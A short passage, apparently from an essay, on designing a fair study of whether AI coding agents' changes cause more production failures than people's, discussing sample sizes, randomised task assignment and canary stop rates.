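A large sample alone would not make the comparison fair, because teams choose which work to give to agents. Siddiq and colleagues' 33,596 pull requests would be enough for one of the two groups at the 0.5% and 0.7% rates, but their figures show whether people merged the changes, not whether the changes later failed. A company could get a fairer answer by randomly assigning suitable tasks to agents or people, or by requiring the extra signature for a random half of agents' changes.

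It could also count something more common than outages, such as how often a canary stops a change. Telling a stop rate of 2% from one of 3% takes only about 3,800 independent changes in each group. This would measure only the faults that canaries catch, and how often agents introduce those might not predict how often they introduce the hidden kind that brought down Microsoft's email.
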